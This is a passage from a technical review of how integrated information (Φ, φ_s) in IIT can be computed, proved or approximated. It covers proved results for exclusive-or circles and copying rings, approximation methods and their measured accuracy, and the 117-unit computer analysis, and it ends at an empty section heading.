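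The units in such a system are interchangeable, so two cuts have the same effect if swapping units turns one into the other. This still leaves many distinct cuts for a large mechanism, but Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that only K/2 + 1 of them can be the minimum. For a ten-unit mechanism with itself as the purview, this means checking six cuts instead of about 9.2 trillion.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi used this shortcut to calculate the highest φ_e that mechanisms of each size can reach in this kind of system. In a system of twelve units, mechanisms of seven units can contribute the most in total. Larger ones can each have a higher φ_e, but there are fewer of them. Adding up the values over all sizes gives a much lower limit than the general formula does, and this limit grows almost exactly like 2^N. In tests with four to eight units, the designed systems came close to it. They suggest that the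 limit may hold for every system, but haven't proved this.

The designed systems aren't necessarily complexes, and Zaeemzadeh and Tononi did not address whether they are. The systems are also deterministic, so their φ_s is 0 under the revised formula. The high values therefore show how much cause-effect structure the formulas allow, but they don't establish that IIT would attribute an experience to any of these systems.

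### Complexes with a provably enormous Φ

Mayeux closes part of this gap with the same circle of N exclusive-or units as before, each of which reads itself and the next two. There are two theorems, both for every N of at least eight that isn't a multiple of three. The whole circle is a complex, whatever its present state. And if all the units are ON,

Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. At twenty units the bound is about 2.68 × 10^7, and at forty it is 1.8 × 10^46.

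Proving that the circle is a complex requires a lower bound on its own φ_s and an upper bound for every smaller set. The exclusive-or rule makes both manageable. When a unit loses one or more of its inputs to noise, it turns ON exactly half the time, so the loss across a partition equals the number of units that lose an input. Because N isn't a multiple of three, each state has exactly one possible predecessor, and the cause side gives the same number.

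The next step is to ask how many connections a partition can cut while damaging only a few units. For the ten-unit circle, Mayeux's formulas give these limits:

| Units damaged | Most connections cut | Lowest loss per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 38 | 0.079 |

One partition divides the circle into arcs of four, three and three units and cuts every connection between them except those from one three-unit arc to the other. It damages four units and cuts 57 connections, a ratio of 0.070 damaged units per connection. A partition that damages three units or fewer therefore can't be the minimum, so φ_s is at least 4. Mayeux proves that a cut of this kind has a lower ratio than the alternatives at every size the theorem covers.

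The one-partition bound is enough for the smaller sets. In the complete circle, a break between neighbouring arcs damages two units, because the last two units of an arc both read from beyond its end. If the unit just beyond the end is missing, only the last unit still reads from beyond it. A one-way cut that starts at such a gap and separates half of a set from the rest therefore damages only one unit. For a set of n units, the bound is at most 4n / (n + 1), which is below 4. For nine of the ten units it is 3.6. A single unit can't have a φ_s above 1, so the whole circle has the highest φ_s.

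The lower bound on Φ is the earlier count of relations, at least about 2^(N²/8), multiplied by the minimum strength of each, 2^(−N) / (2N). Both figures are very conservative lower bounds. If the strengths Mayeux calculated for circles of up to thirteen units follow the same pattern at twenty units, the analytical sum over relations gives a Φ of about 1.7 × 10^66, compared with the proved minimum of 2.68 × 10^7.

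Language models wrote the formal proofs of statements that Mayeux had fixed in advance. Lean checked every step, so errors in the reasoning are very unlikely. However, the definitions entered into Lean may not match those of the theory, so Mayeux published them as a separate library that others can inspect.

The theorem holds only for the 2023 formula, because these circles are deterministic, but a little noise would make them complexes under the revised formula too. Suppose each unit gives the wrong output with a small probability, 1 − η. If η is close enough to 1, intrinsic differentiation is the smallest term in the revised formula, and the φ_s of the whole circle is −N × log₂(η). The φ_s of a subset of n units is at most −n × log₂(η), which is lower because n < N, so the whole circle still has the highest φ_s. But the bound on Φ would need a new proof, since even slight noise can change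 which partitions and purviews are selected.

### Noisy networks of copying units

Tanabe starts from networks that already contain noise. Each unit copies one unit (possibly itself) with reliability η, and no two units copy the same one. Such a network consists of one or more separate rings. If there are several, the φ_s of the whole is 0 because no connections run between them. Only one in n of the possible networks of n units forms a single ring, so 90 per cent of those with ten units can be assigned a φ_s of 0 without calculation.

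In a single ring whose units all have the same state, cutting k real connections replaces η with 1/2 for k units, so the loss is k × η^n × log₂(2η). The minimum partition is therefore the one with the lowest ratio of real connections cut to all possible connections cut. This ratio is at least 4/n² with one real connection cut, about 3.5/n² with two, and at least 4.29/n² with three or more. Tanabe proves that the minimum partition cuts exactly two real connections in every ring of three or more units, which gives the term 2η^n × log₂(2η) in the earlier formula for φ_s.

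The best partition has nearly the same shape as the one in Mayeux's proof. It divides the units into three arcs and leaves intact the connections from one arc to one other. For ten units, it also cuts 57 possible connections.

Tanabe calculates φ_s only for the whole network, but the wiring rules supply the rest. Removing any unit breaks the ring, so no smaller set of two or more units is strongly connected, and no unit has a connection to itself. Every smaller set therefore has a φ_s of 0, and the ring is a complex whenever η is between 1/2 and 1. Only single units can be distinctions. Each has its cause in the unit before it and its effect in the unit after it, and its φ_d is η × log₂(2η). Each unit in the ring is then shared by exactly two distinctions, which form a relation. Adding everything up for three or more units gives

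Φ = 1.5 × n × η × log₂(2η).

The table shows the results when the reliability is chosen to make φ_s as high as possible:

| Units | Reliability η | φ_s, revised formula | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.943 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 0.9994 | about 1,497 |

This amounts to completely unfolding a thousand-unit system by hand. The φ_s of a ring approaches 1 but never reaches it, and its Φ grows only in proportion to its size. A ring of a thousand units therefore has a far smaller Φ than Mayeux's circle of twenty.

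### Circuits without a convenient structure

None of these proofs provides a method for an arbitrary circuit. Mayeux's count of damaged units requires every gate to be an exclusive-or gate, and the ring formula requires every unit to have one input. Replacing a single gate in Mayeux's circle would invalidate the proof, even if the circle remained a complex.

Proving that φ_s is low is also much easier than proving that it is high, because one well-chosen partition can establish an upper bound, while a lower bound has to hold for every partition. Identifying a complex requires a lower bound for the candidate set and upper bounds for all the sets that overlap it. Of the roughly 9,200 lines of Lean code specific to Mayeux's circle, about 7,200 prove that it is a complex, even though its units all follow the same simple rule.

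For an irregular circuit with feedback, the wiring rules can eliminate the parts that don't belong to any loop and some of the mechanisms and purviews. This may still leave a strongly connected block of several hundred different gates. One could then look for a weak point and calculate an upper bound on the block's φ_s, but this wouldn't determine whether the block is a complex, contains smaller complexes, or has a φ_s of 0 because of an untested partition.

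## Approximations and substitute measures

Researchers studying irregular circuits, including brains, have mostly had to use approximations. Some shorten the IIT calculation itself. Others use a faster method to search for the minimum partition, usually for a simpler quantity than IIT's own. A third group computes a related measure from recorded activity, without a transition table. Nearly all this work is based on earlier versions of the theory, and much of it doesn't apply to φ_s.

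### Shortcuts inside the IIT 3.0 calculation

PyPhi has two optional shortcuts for IIT 3.0. Both save time when the program cuts a candidate system and finds all its distinctions again.

The first, "cut one", tests fewer cuts. There are 2^n − 2 ways to split n units into two parts and cut the connections from one part to the other. Cut one tries only the 2n cuts that remove either the inputs or the outputs of a single unit. In IIT 3.0, Φ was the smallest loss over all the cuts, so the smallest loss over some of them is an upper bound on Φ.

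The second shortcut, "no new concepts", reduces the work for each cut by rechecking only the mechanisms that already had a distinction in the intact system. Occasionally a cut makes a reducible mechanism irreducible, and the program then misses the new distinction. This could raise or lower the result, so the shortcut gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The published timings for cut one come from the rings of majority gates that also supplied PyPhi's exact running times:

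| Gates in the ring | All cuts | Cut one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 second | about 1 second |
| 5 | about 16 seconds | about 12 seconds |
| 7 | about 2.75 hours | about 38 minutes |

For seven gates, the cut-one approximation reduces the number of cuts from 126 to 14, but the program runs only about four times as fast because it must still do the rest of the calculation. From five gates to seven, the running time grows by a factor of about 14 per gate, compared with 25 for the full search. The approximation therefore makes it practical to analyze one or two more units. If those growth rates continued, a ten-gate ring would take about two months instead of five years, and a twelve-gate ring would take about 35 years.

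Neither shortcut is much use for φ_s. The "no new concepts" shortcut saves no computation, because computing φ_s requires no distinctions. The "cut one" shortcut no longer guarantees an upper bound and can underestimate φ_s, because IIT 4.0 selects a partition by its loss per connection but reports the total loss. For the three gates in state 100, each of the six cuts it would test has a loss of 1, so it would return 1, whereas φ_s is 2 under the 2023 formula. It would also return exactly half the true value for Tanabe's rings of copying units, whatever their size.

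### Faster searches for the minimum partition

The methods in this group use measures built on mutual information, the number of bits one variable provides about another. Each measure compares the system's actual behaviour with a model in which the parts are disconnected. The measures differ in what the model removes. Kitazono and colleagues worked with three of them. Their version of mutual information, Φ_MI, removes every dependence between the parts. Stochastic interaction, Φ_SI, keeps the correlations from one step earlier but removes the parts' influence on each other and any correlation between their present states. Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, removes only the parts' influence on each other from one time step to the next. Removing more can only increase the difference between the model and the system, so Φ_G ≤ Φ_SI ≤ Φ_MI.

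A system of N units can split into two parts in 2^(N−1) − 1 ways, ignoring direction. Queyranne's algorithm finds the best split with on the order of N³ evaluations, provided that the measure f is submodular:

f(S with u) − f(S) ≥ f(T with u) − f(T), whenever T contains all of S.

The algorithm requires a submodular measure, meaning that adding a unit u to a set must raise the value at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. The measure must also give a set and its complement the same value. Of the three measures, only Φ_MI is submodular, but Kitazono and colleagues also tried the algorithm on the other two.

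In simulated systems of 14 variables, small enough for an exhaustive check, the algorithm always found the best partition for Φ_SI. For Φ_G, it did so in every system with random connections and in 97 per cent of those made of two separate blocks. When it failed, the value was close, but the partition cut off one variable instead of separating the blocks. With 50 variables for Φ_SI and 20 for Φ_G, a slower random search found the same partitions as the algorithm in every trial. The two methods also agreed on recordings from 64 electrode pairs on a macaque's brain. Based on the measured times, the algorithm would take about 197 seconds for Φ_SI with 100 variables, compared with about 4 × 10^17 years for an exhaustive search. For Φ_G, it would take a little over two days.

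There are several obstacles to using this algorithm for φ_s:

- The value of a cut in IIT 4.0 depends on its direction, so a set and its complement can have different values.
- IIT 4.0 divides the loss by the number of connections cut. Kitazono and colleagues point out that normalising can destroy submodularity even for Φ_MI.
- IIT 4.0 allows any number of parts. For K parts, the algorithm needs on the order of N^(3(K−1)) evaluations, which is already N^6 for three parts.
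- Each evaluation is cheap only because they assume that the variables follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which a table of variances and correlations fully describes. Two-state units have no such summary in general.

The algorithm might still find good partitions for φ_s, as it did for two measures that lack the required property. Nobody seems to have tested this against exact values.

*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) also reduces computation largely by assuming Gaussian variables. For b such variables, it replaces the full transition table with a matrix of 2b rows and columns, and evaluating one partition takes on the order of b³ steps. Tegmark calls the original computation doubly exponential, but b units have only about 2^(b−1) splits into two parts, so even processing a large table for each split gives only exponential growth.

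Tegmark then avoids testing every split by treating the system as a graph. He deletes all connections weaker than a threshold, which he adjusts until the largest connected piece contains about half the variables. That piece becomes one side of the partition. In 7,000 simulated systems of 16 variables, Tegmark compared this choice with all 12,870 ways of picking half the variables. The method found the exact answer 95 per cent of the time when the worst split lost more than twice as much information as the best, and 99.96 per cent of the time when it lost more than three times as much. When the splits lost fairly similar amounts, the median overestimate of integrated information reached 15 per cent.

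The method works best on systems with an obvious weak point, which a strongly integrated system may not have. In a ring whose connections are all equally strong, any threshold keeps either all of the connections or none, so the method can't divide the ring into two halves.

The quantity in these tests, Φ^M, also differs considerably from φ_s. It is the mutual information between the two parts over two time steps, minus what they already shared at the first step. It can be positive when only one part influences the other, in which case φ_s is zero. Tegmark also leaves open how to compare splits of unequal size, whereas IIT 4.0 compares them by dividing by the number of connections cut.

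The graph method could still supply candidate partitions for φ_s. For a circuit of noisy gates, Tegmark proposes using the probability that flipping one unit flips another as the strength of the connection between them. Applying the single-partition formula to the resulting partition would give an upper bound on φ_s.

In *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, Toker and Sommer (2016) replaced the search for the minimum information partition with a split into modules, groups of units with many connections among themselves and few to the rest. Finding the modules takes on the order of N log N steps for a network of N units. They then calculated two measures across the modules from recorded activity. Φ* is the information lost about the system's state at another moment when that state is decoded as if the parts were independent. Φ^AR uses linear regression to compare how well the whole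 and the parts predict their own past. Both took less than five seconds for the largest networks they timed.

To test accuracy, Toker and Sommer simulated 15 random networks of twelve units, cut each in half in all 462 possible ways, and checked whether each measure was reliably higher for the intact network. Causal density, the average strength of the influence between pairs of units, was the most accurate measure and needs no partition. Any good measure should pass this test, but passing it doesn't show that a measure is close to Φ.

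Their results also suggest that changing the partition has a larger effect than changing the measure. In 100 further networks, Φ* and Φ^AR had a correlation of 0.88 when both used the modules as parts, and 0.96 when both used single units. But Φ* across the modules had a correlation of only 0.67 with Φ* across single units. A fast calculation across a convenient partition can therefore rank networks quite differently from one across the minimum partition.

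### Measures computed from recorded activity

Φ*, Φ_G and Φ^AR were designed for recordings made without setting neurons to chosen states. They measure statistical dependence in the states that occurred, whereas IIT's Φ depends on what would happen in every possible state.

The difference can be large even in tiny systems. Tegmark gives the example of two units that always match each other and take a new random value at every step. Neither unit influences the next step, so Φ* is correctly 0, but Φ^M is 1 bit because the units share a bit at the second step as well as the first.

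Other formulas can give negative values. *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers* (2024) applies a "practical" version of IIT to transformers, the networks behind most language models. This version calculates how much information the whole system's past gives about its present, then subtracts the same quantity for each part. Suppose two units always match and never change, but start in a random state. The whole carries 1 bit from past to present and so does each part, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A negative amount of integration is hard to interpret, and Tegmark lists this as a defect of the formula.

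Measures of signal complexity are further from IIT's mathematics. Lempel–Ziv complexity, for example, counts the distinct patterns in a recording, much as a file-compression program does. Random noise has high Lempel–Ziv complexity but no integration. The perturbational complexity index applies a similar idea to the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues describe the index as the most accurate clinical marker of consciousness, and count its success as support for IIT's prediction that consciousness needs both integration and a large repertoire of states. Even if they are right, a good marker in human patients is not necessarily a good estimate of Φ in other systems.

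Recordings of a brain miss nearly all its neurons, and unrecorded units cause a further problem that no formula can fix. He and colleagues studied four-unit networks in which one unit goes unrecorded. In one case, the same recordings could have come from any of a continuous range of networks, whose φ_s values ran from 0 to 1.13 bits, apart from a jump at a tie. They proved that any valid 95 per cent interval for φ_s in that case must have an average width of at least 1.02 bits, out of a possible 1.21, however long the recording.

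Researchers still use substitute measures. For example, *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) reports that an IIT-inspired measure rose and then fell over repeated sessions with cultured cortical neurons. Such a result can be evidence of how neural activity changes with learning, but it doesn't establish that IIT's Φ changed in the same way.

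### How closely the estimates followed Φ

The most thorough comparison with exact values is by Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*. They generated 2,032 random networks, of which 131 had three units, 675 had four, 866 had five and 360 had six. Each unit turned ON if its excitatory inputs outnumbered its inhibitory ones. The networks had no noise, outside input or connections from a unit to itself. Nilsen and colleagues used PyPhi to calculate the IIT 3.0 value of Φ for 61,224 states.

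Most of the measures that need little computation give one value for a whole network, regardless of its current state. Nilsen and colleagues therefore also compared the estimates with "peak Φ", the highest Φ that a network has in any state. They produced recordings by putting each network into every possible state and letting it run.

| Estimate | Correlation with Φ, state by state | Correlation with peak Φ |
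|---|---|---|
| *Requires the transition table* | | |
| Cut one | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| No new concepts | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Treating the whole network as the complex | 0.936 | 0.977 |
| The same, after removing units that can't belong | 0.955 | 0.987 |
| Exact Φ in five random states | – | 0.859 |
| Φ from IIT 2.0 | 0.622 | 0.838 |
| Hybrid of the 2.0 and 3.0 measures | 0.473 | 0.832 |
| Number of reachable states | – | 0.827 |
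| Total variance of the units | – | 0.718 |
| *Requires only recorded activity* | | |
| Φ* | – | 0.816 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | – | 0.722 |
| Entropy of the states visited | – | 0.711 |
| Stochastic interaction | – | 0.537 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.306 |

The first five rows show how well the points fit a straight line, and most of the others show only how well the rankings agree. Nilsen and colleagues had time to calculate the faster measures for only 309 of the 360 six-unit networks.

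The close approximations are very accurate but save little computation. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that they allow only a marginal increase in network size, since they still require the full transition table and the computation they need still grows exponentially. For example, treating the whole network as the complex avoids the search over subsets but still requires calculating Φ for the whole network, which is the largest candidate.

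The measures that need little computation can handle much larger systems but agree less well with Φ. Part of their agreement comes from the many networks with a peak Φ of exactly 0, typically because they had no effective feedback, or exactly 1, typically because they acted as a simple one-way loop. Without these networks, the correlation dropped from 0.827 to 0.703 for the number of reachable states, from 0.816 to 0.698 for Φ*, and from 0.722 to 0.616 for Lempel–Ziv complexity. The correlations for the close approximations hardly changed.

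The errors were also lopsided. A low score on most of the faster measures, including Φ* and Lempel–Ziv complexity, usually meant a low peak Φ, but a high score could occur with almost any peak Φ. One cluster of networks, for example, had a high Φ* and a low Φ. Nilsen and colleagues suggest using the better measures as negative markers or for comparing groups of networks, but not for judging an individual network. This seriously limits their use for determining whether a particular system is conscious according to IIT.

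Fast search methods don't help much if the measure they optimize correlates poorly with Φ. Queyranne's algorithm has its strongest guarantee for mutual information, but mutual information had the lowest correlation with Φ in the study. The algorithm also found the best split for stochastic interaction in every test, but that measure's correlation with Φ was only 0.537.

The test conditions were also easier for the measures that need less computation than conditions in a brain would be, because the recordings covered every starting state, included every unit and contained no noise. An earlier comparison, using small simulated creatures controlled by general logic gates, had found weaker correlations for some of the same measures. Nilsen and colleagues think the type of network probably explains the difference. If so, the correlations in the table, which come from random threshold networks,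 may not hold for other types of network, even those of the same size.

### Estimates for IIT 4.0

All of those comparisons used IIT 3.0. Φ from IIT 2.0 had a correlation of only 0.622 with Φ from IIT 3.0 for the same states, so a measure that approximates Φ well in one version may not do so in the next.

Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, provide one of the few comparisons that include IIT 4.0. They trained simulated agents to avoid walls and analysed the agents' internal models, which had two, three or four two-state units. The IIT 4.0 Φ correlated with φ_s and the IIT 3.0 value, and more weakly with an IIT 2.0-style measure and a general measure of statistical dependence. The measures had widely different scales, so even a good correlation wouldn't let someone convert one value into another. Langer and colleagues stopped at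 four units because the IIT 3.0 and 4.0 measures take so much computation.

Marshall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had systematically quantified the errors of approximations like these. They also said that Φ*, Φ_G and a similar measure can't reliably test the theory, because nobody has systematically validated them against φ_s. They propose two methods. The first is to test only a promising selection of states and partitions, chosen with the help of the network's graph. The second is to sample states and partitions at random and either report φ_s with a 95 per cent confidence interval or test the hypothesis that φ_s is zero. They would calibrate both methods on networks small enough for an exact calculation, measure how the error changes with size and structure, and extrapolate to larger networks. They don't report any results from this research plan.

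Random sampling of cuts is poorly suited to estimating φ_s, because φ_s depends on a minimum rather than an average. A ten-unit system has about 40 million cuts. If only one of them is the minimum, a random sample of a million has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including it. The other sampled cuts reveal little about how low the minimum is, unless one assumes something about the rare cuts with very low losses. Testing whether φ_s is zero has the same difficulty, since a single cut without any loss makes it zero. Marshall and colleagues also mention sampling guided by the network's features, which would probably do better than random sampling.

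He and colleagues address a different source of error, uncertainty about the transition table. They set the units to chosen states, observed 262,144 transitions, fitted model networks to them, and calculated φ_s from each fitted model. The models predicted the transitions almost perfectly, but because φ_s can change abruptly, 1 per cent of the models gave a value wrong by more than 20 per cent.

Testing whether φ_s is above a threshold is safer than estimating its value. In one network with tied partitions, ordinary estimates were wrong by 0.80 bits, but with 65,536 transitions He and colleagues could establish in every dataset that φ_s was above 0.31. The number of transitions needed also depended on the statistical test. In another case, where they knew the wiring, establishing that φ_s was above 1.004 took about 260,000 transitions if they first estimated the whole transition table, but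 about 53,000 if they tested the claim directly.

These results come with error guarantees, which the older approximations lack, but they are for networks of four and five units, which are small enough to test every partition. The transition table of an engineered circuit is usually known, so the main difficulty is searching the partitions, and better statistics don't remove that difficulty.

Machine learning hasn't solved the problem either. The models fitted by He and colleagues learn the transition table, from which φ_s is then calculated exactly. *Optimizing Integrated Information with a Prior Guided Random Search Algorithm* (2022) presents a guided search for transition tables with a high Φ, in networks of up to six units, but the search doesn't estimate Φ for a given large network. No one seems to have published a neural network that predicts φ_s directly for systems too large for exact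 calculation. Training one on exact values from small systems would be easy enough, but its accuracy on large systems would be hard to check without exact values for those too.

### Why success in small networks may not carry over

One can measure an approximation's error only where the exact answer is known. For general networks this means small ones, and some approximations look good there for reasons that disappear as the network grows. Cut one is a clear example:

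| Units | One-way splits into two parts | Tested by cut one | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 6 | 62 | 12 | 19% |
| 10 | 1,022 | 20 | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 40 | 0.004% |

For three units, cut one is the same as the full search, so its error must be zero. Even for six units, it tests almost a fifth of the splits. Its correlation of 0.999 is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a network of 20 units. The evidence is weaker still if the network consists of two large, loosely connected halves, because the best cut would then separate the halves, and cut one never tests that cut.

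The networks also change with size. In Nilsen and colleagues' sample, the average Φ rose from 0.015 for three units to 0.386 for six, and the share of networks with a peak Φ of zero fell. Those zero-Φ networks had strengthened the correlations between the substitute measures and Φ. If the trend continues, a random sample of larger networks will contain fewer zero-Φ networks, and the correlations could fall for that reason alone.

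Extrapolating is still reasonable if the error follows a clear pattern across several sizes and many kinds of network. But a pattern found in networks of three to eight units would have to hold over a vast range of sizes before it could be used to estimate the error for a brain region or a computer chip. New kinds of partition, and macro units made of many parts, may become important only in systems too large to include in the calibration.

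Proofs give the exact φ_s of Tanabe's rings and Mayeux's circles at any size, so researchers could test an estimator meant for a thousand units on a thousand-unit ring. A wrong value would show that the estimator doesn't work reliably at that size, but a correct one would be weaker evidence, because a ring is very regular and the estimator might still fail on an irregular circuit. A collection of large irregular networks with proved values would make a better test, but nobody seems to have built one.

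### A number is not a structure

Almost all of these methods return a single number. Nilsen and colleagues note that every quick-to-compute measure they knew of treated the system as a whole, and they suggest that future measures could combine values from many subsets of units. This would be closer to how IIT builds a cause-effect structure, but summing the values would still give a single number rather than a structure.

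PyPhi's two shortcuts are partial exceptions. They change only the comparison with the cut system, so the distinctions of the intact system are still exact, but finding them takes as much computation as it would without the shortcuts. A fitted model with only a few units can also produce a structure, since one can unfold it like any other transition table.

One result suggests that cause-effect structures might be easier to approximate than φ_s. In the four-unit network where He and colleagues found that φ_s dropped from 1.13 to 0.33, the full structure changed by only 0.02 per cent. But this is only one network, and near-ties between causes can have the opposite effect.

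An approximate structure would also need a measure of its error. Marshall and colleagues plan to develop a distance between the structures of different systems that doesn't depend on how the units are labelled. In principle, computing it means trying every way of matching one system's units to the other's, which is about 3.6 million ways for two ten-unit systems. Comparing an estimate with the exact structure of the same network would be simpler because the units already match, but it would require the exact structure.

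## What has been calculated about computers and what is inferred

The developers of IIT drew a conclusion about digital computers years before they published an analysis of one. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, wrote in their abstract that computers "would experience next to nothing", even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain, and they repeated this in the journal version (Tononi and Koch, 2015). In the body of the paper, however, they only "suspect" that a computer would break down into many small complexes, because its gates have few inputs and outputs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which argues against their conclusion, accordingly treats it as a hypothesis.

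A system whose units each have few inputs can still form a large complex, depending on how the connections are arranged. Each unit in Mayeux's circles has three inputs and each unit in Tanabe's rings has one, yet both can be complexes with any number of units (the circles only under the 2023 formula).

Later papers moved towards reasons of that kind. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) still expects that a computer would "likely" break down into many parts, whatever software it runs. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) argues that computers are poorly suited to a high Φ because their organisation is highly modular and typically feed-forward. "Feed-forward" describes the circuits between one register and the next quite well, but a whole computer is not feed-forward, because any machine that stores a result and uses it again contains a loop.

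### A 117-unit computer

The calculation comes from *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* by Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024, revised 2025). They took a small system of logic units, designed a simple computer that simulates it exactly, and analysed both with IIT.

The target has four units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 and resembles a von Neumann machine, the standard design in which a stored program controls operations on stored data. As Marshall and colleagues describe it, the computer works like this:

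1. Data registers hold the current state of the simulated P, Q, R and S.
2. Program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table. Four units have 16 states, so the table needs 64 entries.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, uses the current state to look up the next one.
4. Buffers store the next state until the clock allows the data registers to change.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the target. Its data registers, read once every eight updates, show the same sequence of states as the target for as long as both run.

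The target is a single complex whose Φ is high for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of 0 and splits into 24 small complexes, none with Φ above 6. Complexes can't overlap, so these average fewer than five units each. For comparison, the three gates that count coins have a Φ of 21. Marshall and colleagues add that the result holds across the computer's states.

Findlay and colleagues then changed the target to four units that follow Rule 110. Under this rule, a cell's next state is OFF only if the cell and its two neighbours are all ON, all three are OFF, or only the left neighbour is ON. The new target's cause-effect structure is very different from the old one's. The computer, running the new table, still has only small and simple structures, so one machine can change its function while its structure stays much the same.

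Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, object that the target and the computer aren't computationally equivalent. They have a point, since the target's units act on one another directly, whereas the computer looks up the answer in a table. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the algorithm, not just the sequence of states, could accept every number in the study and still believe the right program would be conscious. Findlay and colleagues claim only that a computer could "possibly" simulate even our neurons without having our experience.

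### Searching 10^35 subsets

A network of 117 units has about 1.7 × 10^35 subsets. A program that tested a billion of them per second, however many partitions each test involved, would need about 5 × 10^18 years, so nobody could have found the 24 complexes by exhaustive search.

Marshall and colleagues explain that von Neumann machines have bottlenecks, central components through which most influences must pass, and that these allow "computational shortcuts and optimizations". They don't list the shortcuts or say which are proofs and which are rules of thumb. The difference matters because a rule of thumb about where to look can be enough to find 24 complexes, but only a proof can establish that no larger set overlapping them has a higher φ_s.

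The result for the whole machine is easy to prove if its clock, like an ordinary one, drives the other parts and receives no input from them. The machine is then not strongly connected, so its φ_s is 0. For the same reason, φ_s is 0 for every set that includes the clock and something it drives.

Sets inside the remaining loops are harder to exclude, because doing so requires a zero-loss cut or a low enough upper bound. In a regular design, one such argument may cover many sets at once, so a complete proof for 117 units is plausible. But the proof would rest mainly on arguments about wiring, with computer calculations used only for a few small pieces.

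### From 117 units to a real chip

Marshall and colleagues also say that the simulated computer can be extended to any size, and that the features that break it up "persist regardless of scale". Their conclusion covers standard architectures in general, so the question is which parts of the argument still hold for a chip with billions of transistors.

The connectivity test is fast enough for a large chip, but a real processor has loops almost everywhere. Its arithmetic circuits read from registers and write back to them, and the processor reads and changes its memory. The connectivity test alone could therefore leave most of the chip in a single block.

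Narrow bottlenecks make it much easier to prove that a toy machine is not a complex than to prove the same of a real one, which has wide data paths. If 64 wires run from one half of a chip to the other, the single-partition bound puts the chip's φ_s below 256, however many gates each half contains. This bound rules out the chip as a complex only if an overlapping set has a φ_s of at least 256. Cutting the inputs to one two-input gate loses at most 2, so a set of n such gates has a φ_s of at most 2n and would need at least 128 gates to reach 256. With a single wire between the halves, the bound would be 4, which a small set might well exceed.

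Many wires make no difference at a given moment. For example, the output of a memory cell that the processor isn't reading goes to an AND gate whose other input, the select line, is OFF, so the gate will be OFF at the next step whatever the cell contains. If a set of units includes this cell and something outside it, we can cut only the connections from the cell to the rest. The cut replaces the cell's value with noise, which changes no probabilities, so the loss on the effect side is zero, and so is φ_s. This reasoning applies to every unread cell at once, even if there are billions, so at the grain of single gates, none of them can belong to a complex that extends beyond the cell itself.

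This follows from the formula, and it explains why a computer might fragment despite its loops. But it applies only to cells that nothing is reading, and it leaves open what happens among the arithmetic circuits and registers active in the same step. It also assumes that a time step is a single gate update. Over a step long enough for the processor to read the cell, the cell's value could matter.

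A circuit diagram also leaves out some physical influences. On many chips, temperature and workload affect the clock's speed, so the clock receives feedback. Neighbouring wires can disturb each other, and all the gates share a power supply. Engineers try to keep these effects too weak to change the result of a computation. But IIT has no general rule for ignoring weak connections, so a cut with zero loss in a model that omits them might have a nonzero loss on the physical chip.

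Finally, the claim that computers have no high-Φ complexes can hold at most for computers as people usually build them, not for every digital circuit. An engineer could build Mayeux's circle from exclusive-or gates and registers on an otherwise normal chip. If each gate and its register count as one unit, a circle of twenty units would be a complex with an enormous Φ under the 2023 formula, unless its connections to the rest of the chip or analysis at a finer grain changed the result. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) counts IIT among the theories most liberal about machines, since it implies that some current AI systems are slightly conscious and that we could easily design ones with as much consciousness as we liked.

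Other papers nevertheless treat the verdict as settled. According to *Life as Plasmas* (2026), IIT's rules "force" the maximum of Φ in a conventional computer to lie in individual feed-forward gates, and an exact brain simulation would have a Φ of about zero. Neither statement matches the 117-unit result, whose complexes contain distinctions and relations and have Φ values of up to 6. A gate with no connection back to itself can't be a complex on its own, because it has no causal power over itself.

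### The choice of grain

One could try to attribute the target's Φ-structure to the computer by describing the computer more coarsely. If one treats eight updates as a single time step and groups the gates into four large units built around the data registers, the machine appears to behave exactly like its target. The two would then have the same transition table and therefore the same Φ-structure.

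IIT's test for macro units rules this out. A register together with the circuits that update it would probably fail the test, because the machine splits into small pieces at the gate level. The four simulated units also rely on the same program and clock, and two macro units may not share hardware in this way. Marshall and colleagues briefly give similar reasons, saying that the computer's actual units don't correspond to the function it performs and that the bottlenecks still prevent a high-Φ complex at coarser grains.

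This is a good argument against the one grain that a functionalist would choose. Tiny Blue Dot's *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*, which describes the research project that Tononi leads, makes the much broader claim that the conclusion holds "no matter how" one groups the gates in space and time. No one could check that by trying every grouping. Four gates over eight updates have 2^32 possible sequences of states, and the number of ways to sort those sequences into ON and OFF has about 1.3 billion digits. A proof would have to show that some weakness in the wiring affects every grouping, for example that no group spanning a bottleneck can pass the test for a unit.

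*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects that picking hardware elements as the units is itself a choice imposed from outside. IIT's answer is that, in principle, φ_s determines the units, not the researcher. But this answer depends on how thoroughly researchers search the candidate units. If they start with logic gates because the diagram shows logic gates, they rule out smaller candidates, such as transistors and the charges inside them, without testing them. The 117-unit model includes neither transistors nor charges.

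### What each verdict requires

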